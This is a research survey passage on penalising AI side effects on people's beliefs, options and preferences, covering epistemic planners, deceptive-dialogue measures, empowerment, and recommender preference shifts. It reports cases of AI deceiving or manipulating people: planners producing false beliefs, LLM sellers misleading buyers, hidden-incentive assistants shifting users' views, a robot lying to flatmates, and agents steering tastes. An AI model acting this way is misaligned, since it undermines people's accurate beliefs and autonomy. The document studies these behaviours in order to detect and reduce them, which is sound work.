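In a later paper, *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described starting situation to a goal. The planner keeps track of what everyone believes. It must achieve the goal, and it tries to satisfy as many weighted preferences as it can. For example, a robot might have the goal of moving an object to the kitchen and a preference that Bob should know where it is. The group had already used preferences against physical side effects in planning, and the new paper applies the same idea to beliefs.

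The program can generate a preference for every person and every fact, such as a preference that this person should have a true belief about this fact, so the designer doesn't have to write each one. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith show how to translate the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem, and prove that the two problems have the same best plan.

They tested this on two standard puzzles in which characters move between rooms and make announcements, which may be false. In the largest version, eight characters each start with a secret. Given a goal with two conditions and no preferences, the planner found a 4-step plan. When it also had to spread true beliefs, it found a 19-step plan that produced 63 true beliefs, out of at most 64. In another version with eight characters, it found a plan that produced only 37 in its 30 seconds of search, although better plans exist.

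This approach penalizes the false belief of the person who leaves town, provided that the designer has included the relevant fact. However, it does not by itself distinguish useful truths from harmful ones. A general preference for true beliefs favours telling everyone about the surprise party, so the designer would have to make an exception. Under the formal definition, a person's belief also counts as true if the planner believes the same fact and believes that the person does too, so a mistaken planner could satisfy the preference by passing on its mistake.

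The method works equally well for producing false beliefs. In some of the tests, the researchers had the planner seek misconceptions instead of true beliefs. On the 63-belief problem, it found a 16-step plan that left the characters with 51 false beliefs. A designer who wants to prevent deception would give false beliefs a negative weight, but the test shows that a small change is enough to make the planner create them instead.

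### Language models as a source of belief estimates

The characters in these puzzles form beliefs by simple rules, whereas real people forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and miss obvious conclusions. In a talk in December 2023, McIlraith argued that epistemic side effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because everyone can see a broken vase, but nobody can inspect what is in another person's head. The 2023 paper had suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation.

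In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built something close to this. In one of their tasks, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house, and another plays the buyer. After each of the seller's messages, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about features of the house, such as whether it has a garage. The researchers compare these beliefs with the truth and call the difference belief misalignment.

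They also tested an older measure that adds up how much the listener's beliefs change. It has the same fault as a penalty on every change in what people can attain, because a truth and a lie can score the same. Belief misalignment separates them by measuring how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth. If the house has a garage, a buyer who ends up 95% sure of it is 5 percentage points from the truth, and one who ends up 5% sure is 95 points away.

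Abdulhai and colleagues found that belief misalignment agreed better with people's judgements of deception than the other measures they tested. When they used it in training, deceptive behaviour fell by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. Penalising a language model for its listener's false beliefs can therefore change how it talks. But the listener in the training was also a language model, and the method required a list of the true facts.

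The best evidence on real people comes from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), in which 1,035 people chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with an AI assistant, GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. Some assistants had a hidden incentive, for example to promote spending on risky investments. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a person would shift toward the belief the assistant was meant to encourage.

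Four language models then read each conversation, together with the person's first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between their predictions and the actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, also GPT-4o, explained about a fifth of the variation, and its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. Someone who predicted that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 15.7 points, the size of the average change, and two of the four models did worse than that.

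The comparison favours a guess of no change a little, because most people changed their rating only slightly and a few changed it a lot. Some of the change must also be noise, because few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, a penalty based on these predictions would often be wrong about the individual. Giving the models the person's age, personality scores and other details made no consistent difference.

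Shen and colleagues also checked whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could be used instead. These tools rate the text of a conversation on qualities such as truthfulness or the use of manipulative tactics. Almost all the ratings had close to zero correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. The highest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. Penalties such as Overman and Bayati's use a similar rating, in which overseers judge how honest an action is. Such ratings may be useful for other reasons, but they are a poor guide to how much a listener's beliefs changed.

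In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics with a chatbot, and their opinions barely shifted. An agent that estimates its influence would need to know which conversations change people's minds, but models may judge this poorly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models with people on whether a particular argument changed someone's mind, and reports only slight agreement for every model.

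Predicting how a person's beliefs will change depends largely on knowing what they believed beforehand. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three comments from Reddit. Six language models then predicted each person's final view on a five-point scale. Given the person's first answer, five of the six showed no systematic lean, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.82 points. When they had to guess the first answer from the person's demographic details and personality, all six failed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also finds that models reproduce people's initial beliefs poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. An agent could better judge whether it has changed someone's mind by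 asking for their view first than by guessing it from a profile.

Pohl and colleagues found that simulated people changed their views more often than real participants did, but tended to change them by less. Most real participants kept their view. If an agent's penalty were based on such a model, the agent would be penalised slightly for many conversations that had no effect and too little for the few that changed someone's mind completely.

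False beliefs are the most important ones for a penalty to detect, and language models have trouble with them. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) cites earlier tests by Suzgun and colleagues in which models often failed to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it was false. The equivalent in a kitchen would be a robot that has a record of the dishes being moved and so denies that the person thinks they are in the old place.

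*Mind or Message?* (2026) suggests another reason for caution. In its simulations, language-model agents talk to each other, and each then says what its partner believes about it. Their answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper explains this apparent grasp of other minds by the fact that both agents base their answers on the same conversation. This method works when the partner is another language model with the same transcript, but a person also remembers what happened before the conversation and may doubt what they hear without saying so.

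All the studies with human participants measured opinions, which are harder to predict than beliefs about where the dishes are. A robot that knows which cupboards a person has looked in can work out most of what they believe about the contents, and the kitchen experiments required only that. But if the robot has told the person that a colleague mocked them, it can't tell from a record of what they saw and heard whether they believed it.

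## Counting a person's lost options as lost reachability

A tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still get it down, but a shorter person may not be able to. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that an agent should consider more than its own abilities. Relative reachability in its usual form gives the robot no penalty, because the robot has lost no options. A designer could keep the formula but change whose losses it adds up.

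Unlike the expected reward that considerate agents try to protect, the resulting measure counts an option as lost even if the person would probably never have used it. It also doesn't require a guess about what the person is likely to want.

### Three ways to lose an option

Let G be a set of options, and let R_H(x; g) be the person's chance of getting to option g from state x. The person-relative version of the formula is

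$$d_H(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max\big(R_H(s'_t; g) - R_H(s_t; g),\, 0\big)$$

As before, the penalty is the average loss compared with the baseline. The difficult part is R_H, because whether someone can paint depends on more than having paints in the house.

Suppose a person has a free evening. In the baseline, they could play the piano, paint, bake a cake or go for a walk, and they know this and would enjoy any of the four. A household robot then breaks the piano, moves the paints to the attic and convinces the person that baking is a waste of time. The person assumes the robot has thrown the paints away. The table gives each option a 1 if it is still open and a 0 if it isn't.

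| Option | What the robot did | Physically open | Also known to the person | Also wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | Broke it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Painting | Hid the paints | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Baking | Talked the person out of it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Walking | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss** | | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

The first measure leaves out the person's ignorance because it is based on the best possible plan, which is to go straight to the attic. The second measure is based on what this person would do if they set out to paint. If there were an even chance that they would look in the attic, painting would count as half lost, and the total would be 0.375.

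The robot could also have left the paints where they were and said it had thrown them away. A person who believed this lie would still be physically able to paint. The lie produces a loss of 0 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second.

The third measure is the disputed one. One argument for it is that a person who has been talked out of baking stops baking, just like a person whose oven is broken, and is less likely to complain. If lost desires don't count, an agent can also steer people away from an option without any penalty. One argument against it is that the person can still bake whenever they want to, which is what people normally mean by having an option. They may also have good reasons for losing interest, yet a doctor who persuades someone to give up smoking would incur the same penalty as a robot that breaks a piano. Because the formula ignores gains, a person who drops baking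 and takes up gardening would count as worse off.

Reachability also doesn't account for what a person gives up to regain an option. Krakovna and colleagues noted that their discounted measure reflects how long it takes to reach a state but not the reward given up on the way, and they suggested adding a term for it. Without such a term, the undiscounted measure would count no loss for a person who could replace the broken piano with their savings.

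### Planning around other people's goals

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues built something close to the first measure into a planner. As in the group's work on considerate agents, the planner assumes that others act only after the agent has finished. A plan has a goal side effect if it makes a goal unachievable for someone who could have achieved it at the start. The designer lists possible goals, says whose they are and gives each a weight. The planner looks for a plan that achieves the agent's own goal while minimizing the total weight of the goals it rules out. If the weights are equal, dividing that total by the number of goals gives the loss in the first column, with the starting state as the baseline.

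In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route puts all three goals out of reach. But the truck can also clean the oil off up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well leaves only one goal out of reach.

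Klassen and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of changing as few facts as possible. In the truck problem, this reduced the number of unrequested changes from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In another problem, it reduced the changes from six to two but ruled out a goal that ordinary planning had left open. Planning to preserve goals avoided every goal side effect in 11 of the 12 problems, all but the truck problem. It took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

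A goal side effect depends on whether any plan for reaching the goal exists, so by this measure a deceived person who is physically free has lost nothing. The researchers' second measure comes closer to capturing this kind of loss. A plan has a policy side effect if another agent's intended way of reaching its goal no longer works, even if another way exists. This measure would count the robot putting the dishes in the wrong cupboard, because the person planned to look in the old one. Ordinary planning caused at least two policy side effects in every problem. In the worst case it caused eight, which the planner reduced to one when it took them into account.

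But this measure checks whether the plan the person had before the agent acted still works. If the robot leaves the dishes in place and lies about where they are, the old plan still works, so there is no policy side effect. Yet the person will no longer follow that plan. To count the lie, the planner would have to predict what the person will do after hearing it.

The method also protects only the goals on the list. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot could disrupt the environment further to preserve those goals and block others that the designer left out. They add that someone could use the same technique to restrict other agents on purpose.

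### How much a person's actions determine

Other researchers avoid listing goals by measuring empowerment, which is the influence a person's actions have on later states. The usual definition, which dates from 2005, is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

Here a is the person's action or sequence of actions, s′ is the state that follows, and the mutual information I is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Empowerment is the highest value of I over all ways of choosing actions. A person who can go through any of four doors into four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits, or 0 if every door leads to the same room.

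Recent work often uses *effective* empowerment, which drops the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour. The two versions give different results when an agent influences what the person thinks. Suppose someone in a hall with four labelled doors is equally likely to want any of the rooms behind the doors, and chooses a door by its label.

| What the agent does | Rooms the person can physically reach | Rooms they would reach if they wanted to | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
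|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes two doors lead to the same room | 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.5 |
| Swaps the labels so that all are wrong | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Says falsely that three rooms are closed | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Persuades the person to want only one room | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When the labels are wrong, the person never gets to the room they want, but both versions stay at 2 bits because the choice of door still determines the room. Effective empowerment does fall after the lie about closed rooms, since the person now always takes the same door, but it falls just as far when the person comes to prefer one room. A designer who uses effective empowerment therefore counts some lost desires as lost options, perhaps unintentionally.

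Empowerment does have one advantage over reachability, which is that it depends on whether the person's choices matter. Suppose an assistant takes someone through all four rooms in turn, whatever the person does. Without discounting, every room is still reachable, but the person's empowerment is zero. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues make this point in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) about states that a person can enter only because of what others do.

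Their experiments show how helping one person can take options away from another. The researchers generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five gridworld in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. Some assistants learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

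| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goals never appeared there. The assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander. The researchers suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

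Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where empowering only the user had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. None of these tests involves deception, since the user and the bystander are both path-planning programs and the assistant can move boxes or freeze someone but can't communicate.

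Language-model assistants can mislead people, and there is already a way to train them to empower people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a programmer has little empowerment while typing routine code, because the next words are predictable and reveal little about what the program will do. Their assistant writes the predictable part and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train it, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in code that people had written. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total likelihood stayed above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 and the total likelihood were 0.9 after one word, 0.7 after two, 0.4 after three and 0.1 after four, the assistant would learn to write the first three words.

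In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When a language model played the programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

These are good results for a method that uses no feedback from people. But the training score depends only on how predictable the code is, so it is the same whether a programmer understands or misunderstands a suggestion they accept.

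### The number of goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham return to goals. They take the discounted probability C_g that the person would attain each goal g if they had it, and combine these into a measure of power in bits:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

With ζ set to 2, as they recommend, someone with four certain options has 2 bits of power. After the robot has broken the piano, hidden the paints and argued against baking, two options remain and the person has 1 bit. This 1-bit drop corresponds to the loss of 0.5 in the earlier example. Hiding the paints counts, provided the robot's model includes the person's mistaken belief. The argument against baking does not count, because the formula measures what people would attain if they had each goal and does not represent which goals they have.

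Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight. Two certain options give 1 bit, while four options that each succeed half the time give 0 bits, because their squared probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

More options do not always give a person more power. In Heitzig and Potham's model of an imperfect chooser, a person with k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. Their power is highest when k is about e^β − 1. If β is 2, that is about six options, which give 1.09 bits of power. Twenty options give only 0.65 bits, because the person picks the wrong one more often. By contrast, an agent that maximizes empowerment in the original sense would offer as many options as it could.

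The possibility that a person will give the wrong order also gives the agent a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent obeys immediately, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and the extra chances for error.

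An injury would reduce a person's later power, so Heitzig and Potham expect, but haven't proved, that their robot will hand over something dangerous only if it predicts that people most probably won't use it to hurt themselves.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* includes a small test of an earlier version of the measure. A locked door separates a person from the square they want to reach, and the robot doesn't know which square that is. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. Opening the door made many more squares accessible, which was enough to produce this behaviour.

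Heitzig and Potham also address conflicts between people. They combine everyone's power with

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have two options, or 1 bit each. The robot could leave the first person with a single option and give the second a thousand. A simple sum would rise from 2 bits to about 10, but P falls slightly, from 0 to −0.001. No number of options for the second person could make up for the first person's loss. This is a strong ethical commitment, and they acknowledge that it may seem extreme.

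Heitzig and Potham's measure uses a model of what people would do, so it penalizes lies that stop people from attaining their goals, but it can also reward lies that help. Suppose two flatmates each clean the kitchen only if they think the other does most of the cleaning. If a robot exaggerates each one's efforts to the other, both clean, and each gains power because they can then cook whatever they like. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to deceive people in this way where correct beliefs about others would make everyone's goals harder to attain. They suggest an extra penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and the robot's model of it. This would discourage the lie by valuing accurate beliefs separately from options.

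Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a stricter standard, which is how much a person can guarantee whatever an AI advisor says. Let ε be the share of the time that the person follows the advice. For a utility function u, the person's power in state x is

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

V is the value that results when the person chooses the best policy π for the occasions when they act on their own and the advisor sends the worst possible messages σ. Suppose a task is worth 1 each time the person does it, and the advisor could always tell them to do something worthless instead. A person who follows advice 30% of the time can guarantee an average of only 0.7, even if all the advice so far has been excellent.

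This measure therefore counts growing reliance as a loss even without deception, but it doesn't count a lie that changes neither the person's reliance nor the state of the task. The person's policy cannot depend on the messages, so the model can't represent someone who changes plans after hearing that the paints are gone. Oberman distinguishes growing reliance, which leaves the person's goals intact, from changes in what the person wants, and leaves those changes for future work.

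### Losing options by no longer wanting them

Changes in what people want are central to *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023). They consider an intent-aligned system, meaning one that tries to do what people want it to do. Such a system does well when people approve of its recommendations, but its recommendations can change what people want, and therefore what they approve of. It may be easier to get people to want simple, predictable things than to solve their complicated problems. If so, optimizing for approval will tend to narrow what people want, even if the system doesn't seek power and never lies. People may not object, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

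Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should make agency a separate part of the objective. They propose adding a term of the form

$$\sum_i U_i\, f(g_i)$$

The function f gives the value of goal i after the agent's action, based on how much the goal would contribute to the person's well-being and whether they could achieve it. U_i is 1 if this value has not fallen, and a penalty factor if it has. The penalty factor is meant to prevent large gains on some goals from making up for the complete loss of others.

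As written, the formula doesn't achieve this. The penalty factor multiplies the goal's remaining value, so it has no effect if an unachievable goal is worth nothing. Suppose a person has four goals worth 1 each, and an action reduces one to 0 and triples another. The total rises from 4 to 5, whatever the penalty factor is. Subtracting an amount for each loss, as relative reachability does, would avoid the problem. It is also unclear whether a deceived person would count as having lost anything, since that depends on whether f accounts for their false beliefs.

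Their simulations show how a truthful assistant could narrow someone's choices. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that pay equally well in the long run, and random influences change how much the person values each one. Over 10,000 choices without an assistant, the person uses all four about equally. The researchers then add an assistant that recommends whichever option it thinks the person values most and slightly increases its value to the person. Each nudge is a two-hundredth the size of the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

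This is partly because nudges in the same direction accumulate, while random influences largely cancel out. A random walk of 10,000 steps typically ends about 100 step lengths from its start, and 10,000 nudges in one direction, each 1/200 of a step long, add up to 50 step lengths. The nudges also reinforce themselves, because the option the assistant promotes becomes the one it is most likely to recommend next.

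All four options stay open, and the assistant tells no lies about them. The person's loss is therefore 0 whether we count only physically closed options or also count changes in what the person knows. It approaches 0.75 if changes in what the person wants count too. Mitelut and colleagues call this kind of result catastrophic for humanity's future, but the simulated person also receives considerably more reward than without the assistant. Someone who thinks options matter only as a means to getting what one wants could call the outcome an improvement. The simulation can't show whether that view is right. It also provides little evidence of how easily real people's values would shift, because the researchers built the assistant's influence into the model.

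They also tested two remedies. An assistant that knew only the person's original values still narrowed the choices, though less severely. A fixed limit on how far the assistant could shift the value of any option preserved the choices much better. It worked by restricting the assistant's influence on what the person wants, without measuring the person's options.

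## Penalizing shifts in preferences directly

The limit Mitelut and colleagues placed on their simulated assistant treats a change in what a person wants as a side effect in its own right. The most developed penalty of this kind comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, songs or posts someone sees. This penalty has to address a problem that doesn't arise for false beliefs.

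Anyone can check a belief about where the dishes are by opening the cupboard, but no fact can show that a taste for jazz is right or wrong. Preferences are also the standard for measuring a loss, so an agent that changes what a person wants changes that standard, as the pill does in Turner's example.

### One listener and three sets of tastes

Suppose a person who likes jazz signs up for a music service in January. Without the service, they would have come to prefer folk by June. The service mostly plays them chart pop, and by June they prefer chart pop. The table shows how much the person would value the music under each set of tastes, from 0 to 10.

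| What the service plays in June | Earlier tastes | Uninfluenced tastes | Later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Folk | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Pop | 2 | 3 | 9 |

No choice scores higher than pop by the person's later tastes. Pop is 7 points worse than the best choice by their earlier tastes, and 6 points worse by their uninfluenced tastes. A penalty for making the person less able to get what they want at the time would be zero, because they could get a 9 in January and can still get a 9 in June.

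Each yardstick has an advantage and a drawback. The later tastes belong to the person who will listen to the music, but the service produced them. The earlier tastes are free of its influence, but using them would hold the person to jazz for life. The uninfluenced tastes allow the person to change, but nobody can observe them, because they are the tastes the person would have had in June without the service's influence.

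An agent can also change people's preferences even when its designer has told it that they are fixed. In the essay *Heroin model*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. It treats the person's preferences as a fact that it can discover but not alter. At first it assumes that people want to avoid heroin, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns that someone who has been forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while someone who hasn't will make a moderate effort to avoid it. The agent assumes that people are rational, so the only preference that fits both facts is a strong desire for heroin if forced to take it and a mild desire to avoid it otherwise. Satisfying a strong desire is worth more than satisfying a mild one, so the agent now forces heroin on the person, behaving worse because it has learned to predict people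 better.

A reader objected that the person's behaviour doesn't support this conclusion. If every outcome after the forced dose were worth 1,000 points less, the person would act exactly the same, because they never get to choose whether the agent forces the dose. The agent's actions therefore depend on what it assumed beforehand. The objection weakens the claim that such an agent will manipulate people, but it also makes a preference penalty harder to design, because a designer can't tell from the choices of the earlier and later selves how to weigh one self's satisfaction against the other's.

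### A penalty for recommender systems

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same question as the research on side effects. A recommender's reward usually measures engagement, such as clicks, and ignores changes in users' tastes. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones.

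Carroll and colleagues' solution is effectively a state-based penalty, though they don't call it one. A user's tastes are part of a hidden state that changes over time, partly in response to what the recommender shows. The penalty depends on how far those tastes are from what they would have been under "safe shifts", which serve as the baseline. They use two baselines. The first is the user's initial tastes. The second is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that shows items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

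They represent both tastes and items as vectors, so that the value of item x to a user with tastes u is the product $x^\top u$. The distance between the actual tastes and the safe ones is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here x_t is the item the user picks at step t under the recommender's policy π. The formula is the value of that item to the user as they now are, minus its value to the user as they would have been. The recommender's objective is engagement minus a weighted sum of the two distances. With a weight of 1/3 on each distance, the objective gives equal weight to the chosen items' scores under the user's actual, initial and natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments.

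To compute the penalty, the recommender has to estimate users' tastes, which can't be observed directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer a user's tastes from the lists the user had been shown and the items they had picked. The training requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because choices are the only evidence. The network also has to infer the user's initial tastes and simulate how they would have developed with random lists. Otherwise, the penalty would miss changes that earlier recommenders had already caused.

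### The results with simulated users

The researchers tested this on simulated users, representing both tastes and items as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it matches their tastes exactly, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it is opposite. Each user expects future lists to resemble the current one and tends to adopt tastes that such lists would satisfy. Users start with tastes around 130° and tend to drift towards 80° when the lists are random. Users with tastes near 270° choose most predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users' tastes there.

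Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which optimize only for the next choice, with long-term ones trained by reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, they used the true rules for how users' preferences change instead of the network's estimates. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
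|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users picked items that would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. With the penalty, the same kind of recommender kept users much closer to their initial and natural tastes. Engagement fell by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, although a company that depends on engagement might consider it a large loss.

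The last column also shows that the distance can be negative. For the penalized long-term recommender, the distance from initial tastes is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. The items its users picked suited their initial tastes better than their current ones, and the formula counts this as a bonus. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing this term blindly would produce a system that tries to keep people's tastes from changing.

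The formula can also miss a large shift, because it measures tastes only through the items people pick. Suppose a user's tastes turn by 90° and the recommender shows only items halfway between the old and new tastes. Each item has a value of 0.71 under both, so the measured distance is zero.

### What simulated users can show

Carroll and colleagues needed simulated users because estimates of a real person's tastes can never be checked against the person's true tastes. In the simulation, a recommender could learn to avoid a shift in preferences when its objective included this penalty, and the method could work without access to users' true tastes. When the researchers trained recommenders entirely on the network's predictions, the penalized one had a true total of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one.

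However, the network scored the unpenalized recommender far too high, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized one was close, at 15.15. It still ranked the two correctly, but its error was largest for the system that changed people's tastes the most, which is where a penalty most needs to be accurate.

The simulation can't show how often or how much real recommenders shift people's tastes, because the researchers deliberately built a world that rewards manipulation. The totals in the table are also not independent evidence that users were better off, since the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the same sum. On the circle, an item's value to two different selves fits on one scale, but its real value to them may not.

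Simulated users also have to pick something from every list, whereas a real person can close the app. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how much this matters. Someone who always clicks ends up with the opinion

$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta)u_0$$

where x₀ is their original opinion, u₀ is the opinion the system promotes, and η is the weight on the original. If x₀ is −1, u₀ is +1 and η is 0.4, the person moves from firmly against to slightly in favour, at 0.2. Someone who gradually uses the system less returns to −1. Carroll and colleagues note that one could add the option of picking nothing, but their experiments did not include it.

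### Eight answers to whose preferences count

The 2022 penalty combines three yardsticks without arguing that any of them is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Carroll also led, takes up the choice itself. It extends the ordinary decision process with a set of cognitive states, Θ, and a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ in the set. The transition rule becomes

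$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action can change both the outside world and the person's way of judging it. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

Adding preferences to the state does not remove this ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide whether to judge an action by the person's current preferences or by the ones they had before, will have later or might have had.

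In the paper's main example, an agent can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it stops, he goes back to normal. In his normal state, Bob gives 10 points to each step on which the agent leaves him alone and −100 to each step on which it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown conspiracy theories. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for two steps totals −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 points for leaving him alone. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so an agent that plans three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

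The paper proves a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can change permanently from the first to the second. If the person's average reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be before, an agent that plans far enough ahead and maximizes their reward at each moment will cause the change.

Two other examples complicate matters. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one, and his assistant could push him into becoming one. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. The table shows whether the best policy under each of the paper's eight objectives influences the person. Bob starts in his normal state, and Diana starts tired.

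| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final reward | Those they have at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | Those they had at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had if the agent had done nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those they have at that step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | No | No | No |
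| Myopic reward | Those they have at that step, with no planning ahead | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen by the designer | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ParetoUD | Every set they could come to have | No | No | No |

The final reward gives an agent the most freedom to manipulate, because it depends only on the preferences a person holds after the agent has finished influencing them. The paper compares this objective to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it. Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommenders trained for long-term engagement.

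Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he does, the agent will keep him that way, and will pull him back if he changes his mind. Using Derek's initial preferences leads the agent to push him into a life he hates, because he initially wanted to be a poet and would have approved. Using his natural preferences leads to the same result, since he would have kept his ambition if the agent had done nothing. So the agent would push Derek under either of the safe shifts in the 2022 penalty.

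### The cost of caution

ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. It allows a policy π only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{no-op}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one where any change that makes one of the person's possible selves better off would make another worse off. The agent may influence the person, but only in ways that none of these selves would count as a loss.

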